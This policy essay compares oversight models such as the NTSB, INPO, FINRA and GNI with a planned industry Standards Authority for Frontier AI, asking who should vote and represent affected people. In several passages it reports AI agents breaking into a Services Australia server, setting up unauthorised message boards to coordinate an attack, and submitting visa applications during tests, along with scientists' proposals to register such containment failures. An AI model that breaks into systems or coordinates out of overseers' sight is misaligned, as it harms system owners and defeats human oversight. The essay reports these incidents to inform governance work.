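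People who live near a plant still receive a good deal of information, because the NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants, publishes their reports and requires operators to report specified events. They can read the government's assessment of the control-room crew, but not INPO's. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after 1979, but regulation also became stricter over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

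INPO's members also have strong reasons to correct one another. A poor rating can raise an operator's insurance costs, and a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may share some of that collective risk. But no American agency licenses frontier models or stations inspectors at the companies that build them, so an AI body that copied INPO's confidentiality would leave the public with much less outside oversight than people living near a nuclear plant have.

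### Public investigations of air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States at public expense. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board can compel people to produce evidence, but its staff cannot know every engine and control system, so it invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to join an investigation as parties. The parties provide engineers and records, check facts and propose findings, but they do not write the analysis or vote on the probable cause.

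The NTSB also decides what the parties may say in public. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, because the company had discussed unpublished details with reporters.

In an NTSB investigation, a party cannot be represented by its lawyers or by anyone who also represents insurers or people seeking compensation. The NTSB gives parties early access to wreckage and evidence because it wants their technical help to find the cause, and the rule is meant to stop anyone using that access to prepare a lawsuit. In practice this favours the manufacturer, which can send its engineers even though it is a likely defendant, while the families of the dead have no representative working alongside them.

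The families receive briefings before the press and may attend public hearings. Like anyone else, they can read the factual record and the final report and watch the board discuss its findings. They can also sue for damages. Federal law keeps the board's report, including its conclusion about the cause, out of those trials, but courts may admit factual reports by its investigators. A family's lawyer must therefore prove fault without the board's conclusion, but can use the facts its investigators collected.

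An agency like the NTSB could have made both OpenAI and Hugging Face parties to its investigation of the July break-in. OpenAI might still have kept trade secrets out of the published report, as companies can at the NTSB, but it could not have excluded its training methods from the inquiry.

### The scientists' proposal for a registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It would set standards for containment (the technical barriers that limit what a system can reach) and keep a registry of failures. Developers would have to report containment failures to it, and the public would later see the reports, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

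The signatories call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks until containment improves. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A registry would be useful on either view, because engineers can learn from recorded failures.

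One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, compared the plan to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. The letter creates no authority, and its signatories want governments and technical experts to help design the body. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has separately suggested a "technology stability board" that would include incident reporting, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

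Press accounts differ on what the registry would contain. BetaKit reports that developers would have to disclose every security incident involving a containment failure, while CNA describes a registry of significant incidents. The Medicare breach would clearly qualify under BetaKit's description but perhaps not under CNA's. Both accounts say that publication would come eventually. Researchers looking for patterns can wait for that, but victims, such as the owner of a vulnerable server, would need a separate and much faster warning.

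### Candour and what victims need to know

The Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The strength of this effect among AI developers is unknown. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, but it was apologizing at the time and had obvious reasons to say so.

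A company can warn a victim without disclosing much about its own work. In a few sentences, OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how the agent had got in, what it had read, what it had created on the server and what OpenAI had found no sign of. It revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. The company could probably have sent much the same message in August. The Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies must submit a finished analysis, but a rule could require a brief warning within days and allow weeks for the explanation. Kwon similarly told the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

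The conflict is sharper when a victim claims compensation. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before agents used one to organise the attack. A claimant would want to know who had noticed this and what they did about it, but the employees who know might keep quiet.

The NTSB's separation of facts from conclusions suits this problem better than INPO's confidentiality. Under the NTSB's approach, the earlier message boards would go on the public record, but the investigators' opinion on whether OpenAI should have acted would stay out of court. Some employees would still withhold information, but an agency that can compel evidence depends less on their voluntary cooperation than invited reviewers do.

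An organisation that is warned promptly may still not pass the warning on to the people affected. Services Australia took at least 50 days to report 117 of the 165 personal data breaches it reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. If the agent had copied patients' records, the patients would have depended on OpenAI to tell Services Australia and then on Services Australia to tell them.

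## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to write guidelines for reporting incidents. OpenAI would then help decide when a developer has to report a break-in like the one at Services Australia.

Nearly everything publicly known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for an article published on 24 September 2026. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of 4 December they had not published a charter, named a director or said who would vote, and there was no reliable report that the authority had started work.

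### From Hassabis's proposal to a working group

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a US-led body, modelled on FINRA, that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could hire leading experts and pay for the computing power that large tests need, The Straits Times reports.

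Hassabis wanted the United States to create the organisation and expected companies to pay for most of it. The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but the version they were planning by September had none.

The White House had drafted an executive order to set up a public-private regulator. According to 李, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. If consensus means that no large company objects, Meta can veto federal involvement in a body it isn't helping to found.

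The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to coordinate on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. OpenAI's confirmation is firmer evidence than the later report because it came from a participant, but it did not establish how the body would work. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026).

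### What the authority would do

SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release. Asianet Newsable does not specify whether this support would be funding, a common testing method or help getting access to models. Funding would give the authority some influence over which evaluators stay in operation, and a common method would let it influence which dangers they test for.

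The authority's incident guidelines would have to define an incident. During tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force on AI, cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As with the Medicare breach, whether Anthropic had to report the case would depend on how the guidelines defined an incident.

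The authority would also define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. Suppose a company has promised to hold back a model it cannot adequately control. To turn that promise into a standard, someone has to choose the tests, set a passing score and decide who can grant an exception. A low passing score would let the company keep its promise without changing anything.

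SAFA would also set qualifications for independent auditors. It could bar a consulting firm from auditing a developer that pays it far more for other work, or it could approve the firm and make the conflict of interest look acceptable. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so they will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA has set any qualifications.

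### What the working group had not decided

Members of the working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some wanted it to supplement the evaluations done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, because they doubted that CAISI had enough resources. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

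The division of work between CAISI and SAFA was still undecided. If CAISI found that a model gave dangerous help to hackers but SAFA's test cleared it, the developer would want to cite SAFA's result, and customers would need to know which test was stricter. Separate tests could expose mistakes, but only if both organisations publish enough for outsiders to compare the results.

Membership and the scope of the first evaluations were also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but that SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. A developer could therefore become subject to a standard it had no part in writing, although it could refuse to comply unless a law required it to.

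The working group considered two people for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist and AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its list for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. Nobody had formally approached some of the candidates, so the names indicate the kind of person the companies had in mind more than who will run the authority.

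The possible scientific advisers have closer ties to the work. Beth Barnes runs METR, whose evaluators SAFA might have to certify. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have the necessary knowledge, but Christiano's tie to OpenAI would rule him out as a public member. None of the reported candidates comes from a consumer, patient or labour organisation.

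The press accounts do not cover how much each company would pay, how many directors the authority would have, what majority a decision would need, whether the public would have a seat or who could publish a bad test result. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

### How FINRA divides its votes

FINRA has settled most of these questions in its by-laws. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed brokers. Brokerage firms pay most of its costs through fees, which depend partly on their revenue and the number of brokers they employ. FINRA also receives money from fines, but its policy is not to consider its budget when setting them.

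FINRA's by-laws allow up to 25 governors (directors). Ten seats belong to the industry, and public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a broker, must outnumber industry governors. If all ten industry seats are filled, there must be at least eleven public governors. The chief executive also has a seat, which makes a board of 22. A simple majority is then twelve votes, so neither the public nor the industry governors can pass a proposal alone when everyone is present.

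Brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, in separate contests by size:

| Size of firm | Registered staff | Governors it helps elect |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 150 | 3 |
| Mid-size | 151 to 499 | 1 |
| Large | 500 or more | 3 |

Each firm has one vote within its group. Small firms make up about nine-tenths of the membership, so they could choose all seven elected governors in a single election. Separate elections prevent this but guarantee small firms three seats. The board appoints the other three industry governors to represent particular kinds of business, such as firms that trade on an exchange floor. It also appoints the public governors, who are supposed to consider investors' interests, but investors can't vote for them.

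Member firms vote on changes to the by-laws, which pass if a majority of those voting agree. The board adopts ordinary rules, such as how a broker must handle a customer's money, without a member vote.

Before FINRA was created, each NASD firm could vote on every seat up for election. In the vote that led to FINRA's creation, NASD asked firms to accept the system of separate elections and offered every member $35,000 if the merger went through. Most of those voting agreed. A small firm sued, alleging that NASD had misled members about how much it could pay them. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that NASD was immune from the suit because changing the by-laws was part of its work as a regulator. Members can therefore use a vote on the by-laws to protect themselves or to give up some of their power.

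### What the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule

FINRA must file its rule changes, including by-law changes, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes comments from anyone and then approves or rejects it. It normally has 45 days to decide but can take up to 240 in difficult cases. Some changes, including most fee increases, take effect when FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

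A firm accused of breaking a rule first goes before a FINRA hearing panel. It can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, where people from outside the industry hold the majority, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, change its rules without its consent and, after a hearing, remove a governor for serious misconduct.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't simply leave, and expulsion usually puts it out of business. A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless its customers, insurers or a government insisted on membership.

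### Criticism of FINRA

Firms and investors complain about FINRA for different reasons. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer true self-regulation because the industry did not control it. She also argued that it was not subject to many of the rules that make government agencies accountable. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, does not apply to FINRA. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, has complained that some of FINRA's public governors have close ties to finance.

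FINRA replies that public governors outnumber industry governors and that the SEC supervises its work. Since 2018 it has also published summaries of its budget and of how it uses money from fines. These measures partly address the complaint about secrecy, but investors still cannot elect or dismiss the governors who are meant to represent the public.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through an expedited hearing, and argued that the SEC could review the decision afterwards. The court objected that the firm could be out of business by then. It did not stop FINRA from holding hearings.

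Public directors and a supervising agency can also both miss a serious problem. Between 2003 and 2005, NASD received warnings from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. A committee of FINRA's board described this failure in 2009, after Stanford's $7 billion fraud had collapsed. The SEC's inspector general later found that some of the agency's staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. The SEC had the legal power to act but did not use it in time.

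### The two bodies compared

| Decision | FINRA | SAFA, as of 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly member firms | Unknown; Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry |
| Who must join | Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public | Nobody by law; membership terms undecided |
| Who sits on the board | Ten industry governors, a larger number of public governors and the chief executive | Unknown |
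| Who chooses public directors | The board | Unknown, including whether there will be any |
| What members vote on | Seven industry seats and changes to the by-laws | Unknown |
| Who approves rules | The board, then usually the SEC | Unknown; no government approval in the reported plan |
| Who examines companies | FINRA's staff, with further inspections by the SEC | Outside evaluators; SAFA's own role undecided |
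| Who controls publication | FINRA publishes disciplinary actions but keeps examination reports confidential | Unknown |
| Who imposes penalties | FINRA's hearing panels | Unknown, including whether SAFA will have penalties |
| Who hears appeals | An internal council, the SEC and federal courts | Unknown; no government appeal in the reported plan |

### What a copy without the SEC would lack

SAFA could write FINRA's board structure into a charter. It could have eleven public directors and ten from companies, hold separate elections for large and small developers, and create an appeal panel with an outside majority. But the founders would have to give up the power to change the charter on their own.

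Suppose such a board requires developers to warn the owner of a computer system within three days of a break-in by an AI agent, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all think the deadline is too short. If the charter lets the three founders amend it by agreement, they could abolish some of the public seats and elect a board that will repeal the rule. At FINRA, both the change to the board and the repeal would have to go through the SEC, and outsiders could object during its review.

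The appeal to an outside agency would also disappear. A small developer that SAFA had wrongly failed could ask the authority's own panel to reconsider, and perhaps sue, but a lawsuit may take longer than the developer can wait. The owner of a hacked system might have no appeal, because SAFA's decision would concern the developer's conduct and the owner might not be a party. FINRA's disciplinary appeals aren't designed for customers either, but a customer can complain to the SEC, which can investigate both the broker and FINRA.

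Because nobody could force a developer to stay, one that expected a bad result could leave before it was published. SAFA could reduce this risk by requiring a year's notice and keeping the right to publish the results of tests already under way, but such a contract can't force a competitor to join.

The founders could fill some of these gaps without waiting for Congress. They could publish proposed rules for comment, send appeals to independent arbitrators and let public directors veto changes to their own seats. But only a government, or buyers who refuse to deal with companies outside the scheme, could compel a reluctant developer to take part.

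### Objections from smaller developers and outside critics

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times reports that he objected over who writes the rules, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect. Gomez and the three companies writing the plan all have a commercial interest in how those questions are settled.

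David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses that use many small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

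His argument would apply to SAFA if it charged by the model. If an audit costs $2 million, a company that audits one flagship model a year pays $2 million, while one that adapts 40 small models for different customers pays $80 million. Exempting less capable models would solve much of this problem, but safety advocates point out that people can download some smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. A capability threshold would have to account for that risk without treating every small model as dangerous, and the founders' rivals have reason to want a vote on where to set it.

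Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Even if every rule reduced a real danger, the founders could still gain a moat because they would know the rules before anyone else and could design their next models to meet them.

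Other critics object to industry control even if smaller developers get a vote. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower pace. Even a sincere executive may prefer limits that preserve his company's lead.

The reported plan gives consumer groups little to vote or comment on. It concentrates on the safety and security of frontier models, but a borrower may be harmed more by an ordinary scoring system that a bank has configured badly. A consumer representative could do little for that borrower if the authority's charter excluded such systems. None of the accounts mentions a complaints procedure, so it is unclear whether a person harmed by a certified model could ask SAFA to investigate.

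Hassabis said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone" at the launch of a set of voluntary AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has not publicly said how many votes in SAFA should go to non-technologists.

### The case for starting before Congress acts

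The founders can argue that waiting for Congress also has drawbacks. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law in response, while developers were releasing more capable models. A joint body could agree on an incident form or a testing method within months, and Congress could later make it compulsory. The White House had asked the companies to reach consensus first, so they can also say they are doing what the government asked.

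Amodei wants legislation that includes independent testing and lets the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. His support for legislation counts against the suspicion that Anthropic supports SAFA merely to avoid regulation, though the company may still want regulation built on standards it helped to write.

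FINRA's history offers some support for starting early. In 1936 investment bankers formed a voluntary conference to continue a code of conduct that had lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it. The conference could do little to firms that ignored it. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC and enforce rules under its supervision, and the conference became NASD, FINRA's predecessor, the following year. The industry already had an organisation when the Act passed, but that organisation needed legal backing to regulate effectively.

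SAFA may get a decision about federal supervision sooner. Clayton's task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to send the president its recommendations. If the authority launches before then, it could write its first rules without knowing whether a government agency will have the power to change them.

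## How users and the public can be represented

If SAFA's founders gave the public a third of the votes, they would still have to decide who would cast them. Several billion people and organizations could claim a seat, including hospitals, rejected loan applicants and the owners of hacked servers.

### Who has a claim to a say

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle often conflicts with the usual practice of tying votes to citizenship or membership. Fung and Gray point out that a democracy organised by territory gives outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests. For example, an Australian patient can vote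 for the government that runs Medicare but not for the US government, which could regulate OpenAI.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is far more demanding than it looks. For example, a safety body might have to decide whether to publish developer F's bad test result. The consequences fall on F's staff and shareholders if it publishes, and on the people whose networks F's model helps someone break into if it doesn't. Nobody can list the people affected until the vote is over, but the result depends on who votes.

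Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But somebody also chose the options on the ballot. The body could have considered banning F's model or warning every hospital in the world, and those options would affect many more people. If the principle covers those options too, it gives almost everyone a vote on almost every decision.

Goodin took this as a reason to expand the electorate, not to abandon the principle. Because there is no world electorate, he also considered having a group limit what it does to outsiders or compensate those it harms. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argued that an ideal democracy could place no limit on who votes but should still limit what they can vote on. Even a body of six companies could adopt both measures. Its charter could forbid members to withhold a warning from the victim of a break-in, however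 the board votes, and make developers pay for the damage their agents cause.

Other replies adjust the size of each person's vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives people more weight the more a decision affects them. The owner of a hacked server would then have a larger vote than an ordinary chatbot user on how quickly developers must report break-ins. But what each person has at stake is hard to measure, and a developer could demand the largest vote by claiming that a delayed release would cost it $500 million.

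Goodin and Tanasoca's alternative, which Angell and Huseby also discuss, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. If there are ten decisions and everyone has ten votes, a patients' group could cast all ten on the rule about break-in warnings. A developer that cared equally about every decision could cast only one on each. Six developers could still cast all 60 of their votes against the rule, but they would have none left for the other nine decisions.

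People can also hold a body accountable without voting in it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* starts from the premise that the public interest has no agreed definition, so it matters who decides what it requires, how they settle disagreements and how they account for the result. The paper therefore argues that the public must be able to contest companies' decisions. A right to challenge a decision and receive reasons could extend to millions of people, whereas a board has room for perhaps twenty. But that right may achieve little if the board that made the decision also hears the challenge.

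A body that wants to give affected people votes has to limit which of them it includes. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that spent a decade studying standards bodies, suggests concentrating on "especially affected communities". In a dispute about internet privacy, these might be people under repressive governments who could face serious consequences if officials read their email. An AI body could start with the owners of systems that AI agents might break into.

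### Four forms of representation

| Form | Who usually chooses the representatives | Who usually pays them | What they can see | Who can remove them | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seats for civil society | Civil society groups | Their own employers | Board papers | Their employers or fellow groups | A decision, if the threshold is high enough or their group has a separate count |
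| Public members | The board or a government agency | The body | Board papers | The board or agency, within the rules | A decision, if they have enough seats |
| Advisory body | The board | Often nobody | Whatever the board shares | The board | Nothing |
| Public comment | Nobody, since anyone can write in | Nobody | The published draft | Nobody | Nothing, though some rules require an answer |
| Citizens' panel | A random draw | The organiser | Briefings from experts | The organiser, within the rules | Nothing, unless someone has agreed to follow its decision |

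The last two rows are variants of the same form of representation, because both bring in members of the public who hold no position in the body.

### Voting seats at the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), launched in 2008, deals with government demands that technology companies censor users or hand over their data. Its member companies commit to protecting free expression and privacy. GNI's *Governance Charter* provides for a board of up to thirteen, including an independent chair. Important decisions need the support of two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group's representatives. With every seat filled, two-thirds means nine votes, and the following numbers can block a decision.

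| Group | Seats | Members of the group who can block by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| Independent chair | 1 | Cannot block alone |

The investors' only representative therefore has a veto. That representative is currently Nick Pelosi of the fund manager Federated Hermes, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors*. Any five members can also block a decision, whichever groups they come from.

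The high threshold applies to changes in GNI's principles, findings that a company complies with them, and expulsions. Two NGOs can stop the companies from weakening the principles or declaring a member compliant when that is in doubt. But four companies can block that member's expulsion, so it could remain in GNI without a finding either way. Budgets and the admission of new members need only half the full board plus one, which the six companies cannot reach on their own.

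Each group selects its own representatives after consulting the others. Representatives normally serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and must leave the board if they leave their organisation. Companies pay dues that help fund GNI, while NGOs pay only nominal dues. The charter does not mention salaries for directors, so the NGOs presumably pay for the time their staff spend on the board.

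The Global Network Initiative (GNI) says in *Who We Are* that its four groups have "equal voice", although companies have six board seats and investors one. Users elect none of the directors. GNI promises in its charter to create a complaints procedure suited to its size, but until one exists, it forwards each complaint to the company concerned. Companies also negotiate fees with the assessors who check them. This resembles the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat, although GNI's board decides which assessors qualify.

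### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice. The board it announced the following January had six company representatives and six outsiders, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. Another outsider, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit but was already developing AI, so not all the outsiders were independent of AI developers.

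By 2020 the Partnership on AI had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups (abangtechco, *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020). Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had joined about a year earlier. It hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights (Access Now, *Artificial intelligence*).

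Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass biometric surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership's publications could not match that position.

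The complaint about consultation suggests that outsiders can fill half a board and most of the membership without changing what companies do. The disagreement over facial recognition, however, would probably have arisen even if the companies had had no extra influence, because the members held "radically differing views". An organisation that wants a ban may achieve more by campaigning for a law than by negotiating with companies that sell the product. Access Now gave this reason for leaving, since more governments were becoming open to bans.

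### Public members and who appoints them

Unlike most civil society representatives, a public member usually isn't backed by an organisation with its own staff and priorities, so it matters more who appoints her. At FINRA, the board appoints public members.

An outside agency can appoint the members instead. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It is funded by fees on listed companies and brokers, but those who pay the fees have no vote on who sits on the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its five full-time members, only two of whom may be accountants. They receive salaries from the board's budget, and their staff can demand documents from the auditors.

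The SEC can also remove members, and it dismissed the chairman in 2021. Public members who depend on a government agency can lose their seats when the government changes, just as company appointees can when they displease their employers. SAFA's founders could instead ask a committee of universities, consumer groups and hospitals to choose its public directors. Fixed terms would make these directors harder to remove. Their power to block decisions would still depend on their number of seats and the consent threshold, as with the three public members on the board of nine.

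### Advice without votes at GIFCT

Only companies sit on the operating board of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which helps online platforms deal with terrorist material. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the founders Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats, and the members elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats in 2026, and Meta chairs the board. An earlier account by GIFCT (2022) also lists X, formerly Twitter.

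GIFCT puts groups other than companies on an Independent Advisory Committee. Most of its members must come from civil society, broadly defined to include researchers and technical experts, and its chair cannot represent a government. The current committee also includes six governments, the European Union and a United Nations counter-terrorism office. The committee meets alongside the operating board and advises the board in an annual report. The board reviews and updates the committee's composition, so the companies being advised influence who sits on the committee.

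If several platforms remove a journalist's video of a massacre because they mistake it for propaganda, a member of GIFCT's advisory committee can raise the case and criticise the companies in the annual report, but cannot make them change the rule. GIFCT's website links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 and to one response from the board. The Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders even less, since it promised an advisory board and apparently never appointed one.

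An AI body could strengthen such a committee without giving it votes. It could let the committee choose its own topics and its members' successors, hire a small staff and publish without approval. It could also require the board to answer each recommendation in writing within 60 days. A board that rejected a warning would then have to explain why before knowing whether an accident would follow.

### Public comment and citizens' panels

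Public comment is open to the most people but tends to attract those whose employers pay them to write. Its influence depends on what the body must do with the comments. The American National Standards Institute requires the standards bodies it accredits to consider each objection, try to resolve it, tell the objector in writing what they decided and why, and offer an appeal. These rules don't let an objector block the standard.

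A citizens' panel is made up of people chosen at random, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The organisers generally pay the members, have experts brief them and give them time to discuss the question. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists recent examples, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI.

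In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that such rules affect only part of one stage of training, and that participants must accept the rest of the model's development as it is. For instance, they might agree that a chatbot should be honest but have no say over whether the company releases it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, notes that there is little evidence about how commercial laboratories involve the public or what they want from doing so.

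*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more powerful panel of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The panel would select three constitutions, which are documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Developers, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures could submit proposals. Developers that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions.

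Frazier's panel could block a proposed constitution by not selecting it, but could not stop the sale of a dangerous model to private customers. Its members would also all be American. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. This would come closer to including everyone affected. But because it would be independent of governments, it would lack their purchasing power and courts, so developers would have to agree in advance to follow its decisions.

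### What happened at 40 other bodies

Researchers have more evidence from multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies share control with groups such as charities, trade unions or governments. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 initiatives that set international standards on subjects from palm oil to factory work. MSI Integrity classifies only one of them, GNI, under technology. Over ten years, its researchers analysed more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings.

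Nearly all the governing bodies included both companies and civil society. Only five of the initiatives, or 13 per cent, included affected people such as workers or local residents, and they did not hold a majority in any of them. Almost a third of the initiatives had no procedure for individuals to complain about abuses. Of the 27 that had one, seven disclosed what happened to specific complaints.

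MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives had failed to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse, but still considered them useful for learning and building trust. It wanted governments to regulate the same industries, and recommended private schemes that workers design and can legally enforce.

Company majorities do not explain the absence of affected people. *The New Regulators* (MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, 2017) found that civil society was the largest group on 18 of 43 governing bodies, slightly more often than industry. Most civil society seats went to professional organisations, whose staff do not necessarily live near the mine or work in the factory. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* adds that these organisations often lack money and technical staff, and need company votes to pass reforms. Opponents can exhaust them by prolonging the process.

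The 2017 count relied on the initiatives' websites, so it could have missed affected people who took part without a public record. Because neither report compares similar companies inside and outside an initiative, they can't show how many abuses would have occurred without one, or whether giving affected people votes would have prevented more.

Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of GNI, disputed the verdict in *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He argued that the initiatives were meant to supplement governments, not replace them, and that prevented violations are hard to count. His long service on GNI's board gives him direct knowledge of GNI and a reason to defend it. He also conceded serious weaknesses, including the absence of trade unions from the governance of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in the clothing industry.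 The two sides mainly disagree about whether to repair these bodies or stop relying on them for protection.

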